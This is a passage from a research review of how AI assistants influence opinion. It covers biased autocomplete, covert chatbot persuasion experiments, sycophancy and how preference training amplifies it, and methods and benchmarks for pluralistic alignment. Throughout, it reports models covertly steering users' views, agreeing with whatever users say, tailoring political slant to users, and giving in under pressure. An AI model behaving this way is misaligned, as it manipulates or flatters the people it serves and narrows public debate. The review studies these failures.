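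Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools with an assistant that favoured it. On a five-point scale, they ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. In the second, participants gave their opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking weeks before they wrote. Those who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its position, while the opinions of those without it did not change. Warning people about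 the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. Neither experiment tested whether the shift lasted.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had about 6,500 people discuss a candidate or ballot measure with a chatbot that argued for one side. Support moved by about 3 points out of 100 in the 2024 US presidential election and by about 10 in the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. Roughly a third of the US effect remained about 41 days later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports British experiments in which 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o lasted a month. Conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message, depending on the model.

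These results show that chatbots can change opinions, but not that they make opinions more alike. Lin and colleagues had some chatbots argue for Kamala Harris and others for Donald Trump, and each moved people toward the candidate it supported. Opinions across a population would converge if all the chatbots people used leaned the same way, or if each chatbot argued against its user's existing views.

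*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's opinions in conditions closer to ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot with web search and other familiar features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations among participants who had used the ordinary version.

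The secret version had few chances to persuade. Four in ten of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added prompts to encourage talk about the economy. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Its users also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. People seldom raise politics with chatbots anyway. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

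Someone using a writing assistant to draft a letter about the voting age has already chosen the subject, so the assistant can influence their opinion without having to raise it. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. All these experiments deliberately made a model take a side, so they do not show how far opinions move when millions of people use an assistant whose only bias is a habit of making the same balanced argument.

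### More partisan but less hostile

Liberals and conservatives on Reddit's largest political forum seem to have moved further apart after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which suggests that AI does not simply draw everyone towards one position. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from the months around the release and the same months a year earlier. Each comment was scored from −1 to +1 by how far its phrases matched those of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative, each by about 0.003. This shift is tiny on the full scale, but most comments score so close to zero that it would move a typical one into the most partisan 30% of its camp. Measures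 of hostility and toxicity fell slightly in both camps.

Wang and colleagues attribute the wider gap to AI-assisted replies echoing the posts they answer. This echoing reinforces agreement with allies more than it softens disagreement with opponents. Replies can therefore become more like the posts they answer, including in tone, while the two camps' positions move further apart. In a controlled experiment, Röttger and colleagues similarly found that AI help made writers seem both more extreme and less angry.

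The explanation is weaker than the before-and-after comparison because it depends on software that guesses which comments involved AI. On average, the software gave comments a 28.6% chance of being human, although three-quarters of the period studied came before ChatGPT's release. The researchers then counted the lowest-scoring 30% as AI-assisted, which must include many comments that people wrote unaided. The measure of partisanship is also flawed, because a reply that repeats a post's vocabulary can score as partisan without taking the post's side. Wang and colleagues stress that they measured what people posted, not what they believed. If a model supplied the politeness, stronger disagreement with less hostility is little evidence of toleration in Forst's sense, which means keeping an objection while accepting the other person's right to differ.

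### The feedback loop

The review by Sourati and colleagues connects these effects in a loop. Models reproduce the most common patterns in their training text, people absorb those patterns from the models, and what people then write helps train later models. The review applies this to language, perspective (the beliefs and values from which people see an issue) and reasoning (how people solve problems).

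Researchers have measured several parts of the loop separately. Argument collapse shows that models' output is narrow. The co-writing experiments show that people take up what models suggest, at least for a short time. Sourati and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI suggestions made Indian participants' essays on subjects such as food more like Americans', with fewer references to local rituals. In another, ChatGPT helped people produce more ideas, but the ideas differed less in meaning. The review also reports that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, and that models lost variety in experiments that trained them on machine-written text.

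The claim that people's unaided thinking becomes narrower over the years is an inference, and Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that long-term studies of people are lacking. Their evidence is weakest on reasoning, because much of it concerns how models reason. They can only suggest that users will come to treat a model's step-by-step format as the correct way to think. Nobody has yet followed the full process in which one generation of models influences its users' writing and that writing helps train the next generation.

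### Why shared influence matters

Even good advice can make a group's judgement worse if everyone takes the same advice. Suppose that 100 people estimate what share of 16-year-olds would vote if the law allowed it. When their errors are independent, many of them cancel out in the average. When the errors are correlated, fewer do. If $r$ is the correlation between any two people's errors, then the average of $n$ estimates is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

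$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With a correlation of 0.1, 100 people are equivalent to about nine independent people (100/10.9). Adding more people barely helps, because even a million are equivalent to no more than ten.

A group's average judgment can get worse even when the advice makes every individual more accurate. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one person's error, which is its average squared size if people err equally in both directions. The variance of the group's average is $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Suppose a chatbot advises 100 people and halves $\sigma^2$ from 1 to 0.5, but raises the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.1. The variance of the average rises from 0.01 to about 0.055. Sourati and colleagues cite a related result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, that decisions can get worse overall when everyone relies on the same algorithm, even if it is the best one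 available.

People are not independent even before they use a chatbot, because they read the same newspapers and talk to one another. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.05, the same chatbot would leave the group slightly better off. The harm therefore depends on how much correlation the chatbot adds, which none of these experiments measured. The formula also applies only to questions with a right answer. Whether 16-year-olds should have the vote is partly a question of values, so there may be no agreed error to correlate. Officials could still lose useful information. If 5,000 consultation letters make the same three arguments, officials may learn how many people support the bill, but the letters add little to their understanding of why.

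### When the reasons are good

People also come to agree because they hear good arguments, and a mediator that prevented this would serve them badly. Some of the evidence on persuasion supports this more favourable reading. When Lin and colleagues stopped their chatbots from using facts and evidence, the persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland, whereas removing personalisation made no significant difference. However, accuracy did not predict how persuasive a chatbot was, and those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

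Good reasons explain less of the co-writing results. Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed one group the assistant's arguments as a plain list before they wrote, and the list influenced people less than the live suggestions did. Unless people read the list less carefully, writing with the assistant influenced them in some way beyond the arguments themselves. The two assistants in the 2023 experiment also moved people in opposite directions by similar amounts. People may still have been reasonable, because each group had seen suggestions for only one side, and it can be sensible to move towards the only case one has heard.

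A better test would randomly assign people to write about the voting age with an assistant that favours 16 or one that favours 18, then show everyone the best arguments and evidence on both sides. If the assistants had changed people's opinions by giving them reasons, the difference between the groups should largely disappear. People should also be able to name the argument that persuaded them, and to reconsider if it turns out to rest on a false claim. A lasting difference would suggest that the assistants had influenced them in some other way. Williams-Ceci and colleagues came close to this test when they told some participants afterwards that the suggestions had been biased. Those participants' opinions did not move back, but the researchers had not shown them the missing arguments.

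## Assistants that agree with whoever is speaking

An assistant that gives everyone the same argument narrows public discussion, and so does one that tells each user they are right, because people then hear only their own opinions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with the views its user expresses.

Suppose 6,000 residents of a town support a bill to lower the voting age from 18 to 16 and 4,000 oppose it. They all tell the same assistant their opinion, and it agrees with each of them. Its answers then match the town's split exactly, with 6,000 for the bill and 4,000 against. A test that measures only whether a model's answers match the spread of views in a population would give it a perfect score, even though the assistant has shown no resident an opposing view.

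Answers can therefore vary across users without varying within a conversation. On the diversity score that Wright and colleagues applied to chatbots' claims, the town's 10,000 answers together score 1.96 out of a possible 2 if each position counts as one claim, but each conversation scores only 1. An assistant that gave every resident both cases at equal length would score 2 in each conversation and overall, so an auditor who pooled the answers could hardly tell the two assistants apart. Agreeing with everyone also does not prevent argument collapse, since the assistant could give all 6,000 supporters the same three arguments.

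Agreement is often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count it as sycophancy only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A resident who wants 16-year-olds to have the vote has made no mistake that needs correcting, but the town's assistant is still sycophantic if it agrees without adding that reasonable people disagree.

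### How preference training rewards agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user believes something false, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Ideal preference training, as before, multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, with $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the penalty's strength. Let $m_1$ be the average of this multiplier over the original model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the average over its correcting answers. If a share $p$ of answers agreed before training, the share afterwards is

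$$p'=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement grows exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Under a strong penalty, whether it grows depends on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. Under a weak penalty, the few highest-scoring answers matter most, so agreement can grow even if agreeing answers score worse on average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, unusually warm and well written, score 3. If the original model agrees half the time, training with $\beta$ at 2 reduces agreement to 45%, but training with $\beta$ at 0.5 raises it to 85%. The derivation works for any behaviour that an answer either shows or lacks, so it also covers agreement with an opinion about the voting age.

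Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each factual prompt in a set. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, so optimising for a reward can also reduce sycophancy.

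Shapira and colleagues trace this bias to the raters and conjecture that it is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they favour answers that match their beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report relevant figures from three public sets of ratings. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers to their own questions. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment contains ratings collected in five countries to study differences in values. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

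| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it appears where the user was right. It is stronger for contested moral claims, which are the closest to political opinions. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

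Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on rules for 20 such values, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% after training on rules that favoured the opposite values. The researchers picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results. A developer who wants an AI mediator to promote harmony could still end up training it to avoid disagreement.

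Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example with $\beta$ at 0.5, a deduction of about 0.86 would bring agreement back down to 50%. They prove that this method changes the trained model as little as possible while stopping the increase in agreement, but they have not tried it in training. The method also requires someone to identify which beliefs are false, which nobody can do for opinions about the voting age. Penalizing all agreement instead would train the model to disagree with whoever is speaking.

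### What an assistant knows about its user

A model can cater to an opinion the user has never stated. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on short news items containing evidence for both sides of an American policy dispute. Some prompts added a first-person opinion, and others described the user as a type of voter, such as a "Committed Conservative". All 13 models moved towards the position they associated with the label. The models that reacted most to labels tended to react least to opinions, so a test using only stated opinions would miss much of the problem.

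AI judges found that the models left out one side's facts in 9% of ordinary answers, 20% of answers to a labelled user and 28% of answers to a user who gave an opinion. When a Committed Conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, two of the models moved to the right, towards the group's typical view and away from the user's own. Such an assistant would poorly serve people who disagree with their own side. These details are uncertain because the judges' ratings of political stance matched human ratings only moderately well.

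*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) provides the best evidence from real accounts. This Princeton audit covered 160 American ChatGPT users in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. A browser extension put each political question to ChatGPT four times through the participant's own account, twice with memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of whether it had used memory. Because ChatGPT's answers to the same question can vary, the repeats showed how much the slant changed by chance.

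With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, which is too little for any one user to notice. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. In one case, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it. The researchers call the analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

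The audit measured the effect of memory, and its questions did not state the user's political position. Conversations that reveal this position may produce more agreement. *AI Pandering* (2026) examined this by having language models play users with various political outlooks. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety over several turns without naming their ideology. The paper reports that ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. The effect was strongest for extreme characters, and few real users are likely to talk like that.

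### Adapting the explanation or the substance

An assistant can adapt an explanation to each person while keeping the same facts, level of confidence, objections and conclusion. It might give a statistician Austria's turnout figures with their margins of error, and explain the same figures to a sixth-former through an example about her class. One way to check is to have each person read the other's answer. The sixth-former may find the statistician's version less interesting, but it should not contain an objection that hers left out.

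By this standard, the chatbots in *AI Pandering* changed the substance of their answers. They expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts and recommended different news sources to users with different politics. The omissions that Fu and colleagues counted also changed the substance.

Emphasis is harder to classify. The Princeton researchers think the slant came from what ChatGPT emphasised, since they found no substantial difference in tone or sources. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes their finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. An assistant can reasonably lead with drug prices for a voter who cares about them, but the requests for voting advice named the voter's main concern whether memory was on or off, so that concern cannot explain why the answers shifted when memory was on.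 Memory may have supplied other concerns the voter really had, in which case some of the shift would be legitimate.

Withholding all personal information would reduce an assistant's inappropriate agreement, but would also make it less able to explain an opponent's view in terms the user recognises. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. They suggest withholding profiles when a task calls for correction or disagreement. A designer could instead generate the answer's claims without the profile, then use the profile only for wording and examples.

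### Does agreement harden opinions?

Sycophantic advice can still bring people who lean in opposite directions closer together. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), about 1,500 Americans faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting than people who had no chat. A more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but did not drive people apart. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

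The chatbot still raised some opposing considerations, and choices converged more in conversations where it raised a larger share of them. Answers to questions with a correct solution also became more accurate, which suggests that people were learning something. Few of the decisions touched on politics, where people may be less willing to change their views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* tested four political topics with 3,285 people. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, it found that standard models did not affect attitudes, though models made more explicitly sycophantic sometimes did.

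*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that when people had to work out a hidden rule behind some numbers, an ordinary chatbot behaved just like one told to supply confirming evidence. Such evidence can make people more certain without giving them better grounds. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Conlon and Schwardmann object that the study compared the sycophantic model with one made to be anti-sycophantic, so it does not show whether people would have done better without AI.

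### Scoping, signalling and repair

If opposing considerations matter within a conversation, a test of pluralism has to examine the conversation itself. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* proposes that an assistant do three things when a user states a contested value. Scoping means marking a view as one of several that people reasonably hold. Signalling means naming an opposing view or evidence that conflicts with the user's view. Repair means changing position only in response to a new argument, new evidence or a value not yet considered, and not because the user insists.

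The paper combines these in a Pluralistic Repair Score. Let $T$ be the set of replies that follow pressure, meaning a message in which the user insists or shows displeasure without offering anything new. Then

$$\text{PRS}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} S_t\,G_t\,\tilde R_t.$$

$S_t$ is 1 if reply $t$ scopes and 0 if not, and $G_t$ is defined the same way for signalling. $\tilde R_t$ is 1 if the assistant holds its position with a justification or changes it for a good reason, 0.5 if its reasons are mixed, and 0 if it simply gives in. The three terms are multiplied, so a reply scores 0 if any of them is 0. Suppose a user insists that the voting-age bill is plain gerrymandering. The assistant replies that this is one reading, gives the case for the bill and explains why it still thinks the question is open, which scores 1. The user insists again, and the assistant apologises and agrees, which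 scores 0 and brings the conversation's score to 0.5.

The paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 two-turn conversations and a May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 100 of them. Three outside annotators coded the replies.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that moved towards the user under pressure | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Changes of position for a good reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
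| Mean Pluralistic Repair Score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Both models scored highest on disputes about facts and lowest on personal relationships. Sonnet scoped its first reply in 24.7% of conversations but its second in 11.6%, so it became less open about other views when the user pressed for agreement.

The figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, and a third of the users' claims were broadly correct. For example, one user planned to document work outside their job description and raise it with HR, and moving towards that user's view is hardly a failure of pluralism. Annotators also had to count a change as giving in whenever its basis was unclear, so the figure for giving in seems to be an upper bound, although the researchers at one point call it a lower bound. Multiplying the score's terms is also harsh, since averaging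 them instead raises Sonnet's score from 0.21 to 0.34. The researchers acknowledge that training a model directly on the score would be unsafe, because the model could learn to add an empty "some say" to every answer or to reject good evidence in order to look principled.

The paper's hardest question is whose standard should decide whether a change of position was principled. Its annotators had to quote a specific reason from the user's reply, which suits academic habits of argument. Suppose a youth worker answers the assistant's doubts about maturity by saying that she has spent twenty years with 16-year-olds and trusts their judgement. If the assistant then changes its position, one annotator might think it responded to relevant experience, while another might think it gave in to a confident user. To handle such disagreements, the paper suggests reporting the range of scores from a varied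 panel, stating which standard of evidence produced each score, or choosing annotators who reflect the people who will use the system. It leaves open who should choose among these options.

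## Training models to express several viewpoints

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three possible aims for developers who don't want a model to repeat one balanced argument or echo each user. Under Overton pluralism, a single answer presents every reasonable view. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time.) Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully adopts a view or set of values on request. Under distributional pluralism, the model expresses each view, over many answers, as often as members of a chosen population would.

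Suppose someone asks whether the voting age should fall to 16. An Overton answer would give the reasons people offer for 16, for 18 and for the compromise of 17. A steerable model, asked to answer as someone who thinks voting requires mature judgement, would argue for 18 on that ground. A distributional model of the town where 60% support the bill would argue for it in about 60% of its answers and against it in the rest, whatever the user's own opinion.

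The three aims suit different uses. A sixth-former who asks once needs the Overton answer, since a distributional model would give her one view chosen at random. The retired teacher drafting a letter needs a model she can steer. Distributional pluralism suits simulation, such as testing a survey on the model before sending it to people.

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. This standard is looser than Rawls's idea of disagreement among people who reason well, because popularity alone can qualify a view. It also invites false balance, in which a weakly supported view is presented as equal to a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but note that models have been poor at this.

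Ordinary training may already push models towards the Overton aim. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that models keep much of the variety they seem to lose in training, because each answer becomes longer and includes points that the untrained model would have spread over several attempts. Some of the loss that Karouzos and colleagues measured could be of this kind. Separate measurements are needed to show whether the longer answers contain the views that people actually hold.

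### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field up to October 2026, give two measures for an Overton answer. If $H$ is the set of views that people hold and $M$ the set that the model presents, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|H|},\qquad \text{validity}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|}.$$

Suppose people hold six views on the voting age: 16 because today's decisions will affect the young for life, 16 because early voting forms a habit, 18 because younger people lack maturity, 18 because that is the age for standing for the Commons, 17 as a compromise, and a referendum before any change. A model presents four views. Three match the first three listed, and the fourth, that 16-year-olds should have half a vote each, matches none of the six. The model presents three of the six views people hold, so coverage is 0.5, and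 three of its four views are ones people hold, so validity is 0.75.

Measuring only coverage would reward a model for guessing. If it listed 20 different views that happened to include all six, its coverage would be 1 and its validity 0.3. Someone also has to decide when two sentences express the same view, or the model could raise its validity by repeating a popular view in different words. Even with careful matching, a low validity score does not prove that the model did something wrong. The half-vote might be a good idea that nobody in the sample had thought of, and Mill would want people to hear it.

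The other aims need other tests. For distributional pluralism, a common measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share for each answer and the population's. Wu and Bodhwani show how this measure can mislead. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers and a model splits 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose. In their second example, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still matches the overall 50%.

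### Preferences for answers the model never gives

Preference training can teach a model only the kinds of answers its raters had the chance to choose. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, people who wanted a religious answer can only pick the best secular one, and the data won't show their preference.

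Developers usually get candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times. If the model gives a traditional or religious answer with probability $q$, the chance of getting at least one in four independent answers is $1-(1-q)^4$. When $q$ is 4%, this is about 15%, the same as the average that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found for traditional answers in sets of four. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably widen the range of values.

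The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely in the same set. They ask one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". With this method, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer that put economic and physical security above self-expression rose from 30% to 53%.

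They also surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to see how much demand goes unmet. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each: one from each end of a scale of values, a balanced one, and the default answer from the model Llama 3.3. People's preferences varied widely in every country. The English answers of 21 models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, where only 41% of people's scores fell. The survey probably overstates how much individuals differ, because each person's position on a scale is based on only about seven choices, so chance could spread the scores. But chance would not explain why all 21 models lean the same way.

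A training experiment then tested whether wider choice helps. The researchers took questions from PRISM, an earlier values dataset, and built three sets of candidate answers: repeated answers from one model, the original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from one model. An AI judge picked whichever answer better fitted a target value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. With the first two sets, the fine-tuned models fitted the target better than the model before fine-tuning only about half the time, no better than chance. With the third, they won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Changing the request therefore helped far more than adding 20 models. The same AI judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn these values from such data, but not that people who hold them would be satisfied.

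The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 people in the five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so a developer can see a 6–4 split where a single rating would show only a winner. How the developer uses that split also matters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on raters' disagreements reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict, though reducing toxicity is not the same as broadening the range of opinions.

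### Rewarding breadth

Community Alignment makes it possible to learn a minority's preference, but a model trained towards traditional values still gives one kind of answer. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train a model to give several views in one answer without being asked to.

The researchers start from a collection of social situations, each with a list of viewpoints. They remove near-duplicates and add viewpoints where needed so that every situation has at least five distinct ones. They then train a small program to score how similar two viewpoints are in meaning. The language model first learns from about 16,000 examples to write a list of perspectives, one per line, followed by a readable summary.

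In the reinforcement stage, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the similarity program compares each list with the reference list. A match counts only if each viewpoint is the other's closest partner and the two are similar enough. The program then removes both and looks for the next pair, so that five versions of one view can't earn credit for five. Each answer gets a reward of roughly

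$$R = 1.5\,c + 0.3\,u + f,$$

where $c$ is coverage, $u$ is the number of distinct views in the answer divided by the number listed, and $f$, at most 0.2, rewards correct format. (In practice the first two terms rise in steps.) Training makes answers that beat their group's average more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for straying far from the starting model.

The reward has no term for validity. In the voting-age example, the answer with four views scores 0.75 for coverage, 0.3 for distinctness and up to 0.2 for format. Removing the half-vote view would not change the reward, so the model has no incentive to leave out a view that nobody holds, as long as it differs from the others.

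The distinctness term helps control length. Without it, the model's answers kept growing after about 20 training steps, because extra text gave more chances of a match. With it, length levelled off and coverage was slightly higher. But giving the two terms equal weight reduced the coverage score on situations with five reference views from 54.6 to 43.7.

The researchers compared their method with two alternatives. One was to ask a model for several perspectives. The other was Modular Pluralism, which uses a group of specialised models. In this test, a larger model merged answers from six small models trained on different communities' perspectives. The first column of scores measures how strongly answers to the researchers' own test questions imply the reference views. The second comes from an adapted version of OvertonBench, a benchmark built on the views of real people.

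| System | Own test (out of 100) | Adapted OvertonBench (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after Overton training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

On its own test, the small trained model clearly beats GPT-5.4, but it had learned from lists of the same kind and format. On the outside benchmark, GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead. It is fairer to compare the small model with itself before training, and Overton training improved it on both tests. A developer with access to a strong model may do about as well with a good prompt.

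Prompting for variety also has limits, as the study of argument collapse found. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) tested prompts on book reviews. Models covered more of the topics that human reviewers raised when asked to write as different characters than when their word choice was made more random. They covered a much smaller share of whole perspectives, meaning the combinations of points that individual reviewers made. In the voting-age debate, a model might mention both immaturity and the lasting effects of today's laws, but never express the view that 16-year-olds are immature and should still get the vote because they have to live with those laws.

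### The Overton benchmark

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OvertonBench, which was built by asking people whether they found their own views in a model's answer. The study recruited 1,208 Americans, representative by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions, of which 15 were political and the rest concerned subjects such as religion, family and work. Each participant considered three questions and, for each one, wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

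Software grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if that group gives its answer an average rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions. On gun control there were six viewpoints, and seven of the eight models covered none of them. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two: the call for stricter laws, which about 61% of respondents shared, and a mixed position, which about 5% shared. Its score on this question was therefore 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters, which raises o4-mini's result to 0.66.

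Over all 60 questions, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.42, with DeepSeek V3 highest. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the score only to 0.69. Under the weighted scoring, an answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 did better.

These figures do not mean that the models left out 60% of opinion. About 60 people answered each question, and the software sorted those who answered the one about firing government workers into 19 groups. Some groups contain only one person, such as the only group that DeepSeek V3 covered on basic income, which made up 1.7% of respondents. An answer can also mention a view without making the people who hold it feel mostly represented, especially if it gives five other views equal space. Poole-Dayan and colleagues treat 1 as the theoretical maximum, but nobody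 has shown that an answer of readable length could reach it.

The human ratings cover models from 2025 or earlier. For newer models, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would have rated the answers to the political questions. The predicted scores were 0.35 for Grok-4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, with o4-mini still highest at 0.36. Such predictions ranked models much as people did, but could be well off for an individual model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a predicted score of 0.33 but scored 0.23 in people's ratings. The 0.441 for GPT-5.4 in the table above comes from a different judge with different instructions, so it does not show that models have improved.

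Covering many views and seeming neutral may pull apart. Among seven models, those with higher scores tended to strike people in another study as more politically slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but the idea is plausible, since a bland answer can offend nobody while representing few people. (Maximum equal approval, which asks for an answer that opposing sides approve of equally, is a different standard again.)

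A single score also does not show which views are missing, a gap that *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) identifies in existing measures. Two models that both score 0.4 could omit the views of quite different people. A model may also do well only when it has no information about its user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with real online discussions and found that the answers covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. A benchmark of anonymous questions would not detect this form of sycophancy.

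### Thin, false and missing views

An answer that presents six views has to be long or give each view little space. The format that Fu, Son and Bogunovic use gives each view a single line. An opponent of voting at 16 may learn from one line that others disagree, but will seldom learn why a sensible person would, which matters because toleration in Forst's sense depends on reasons for acceptance. An assistant could instead list the views briefly and let the user ask for the strongest case for any of them, which would combine the Overton and steerable aims.

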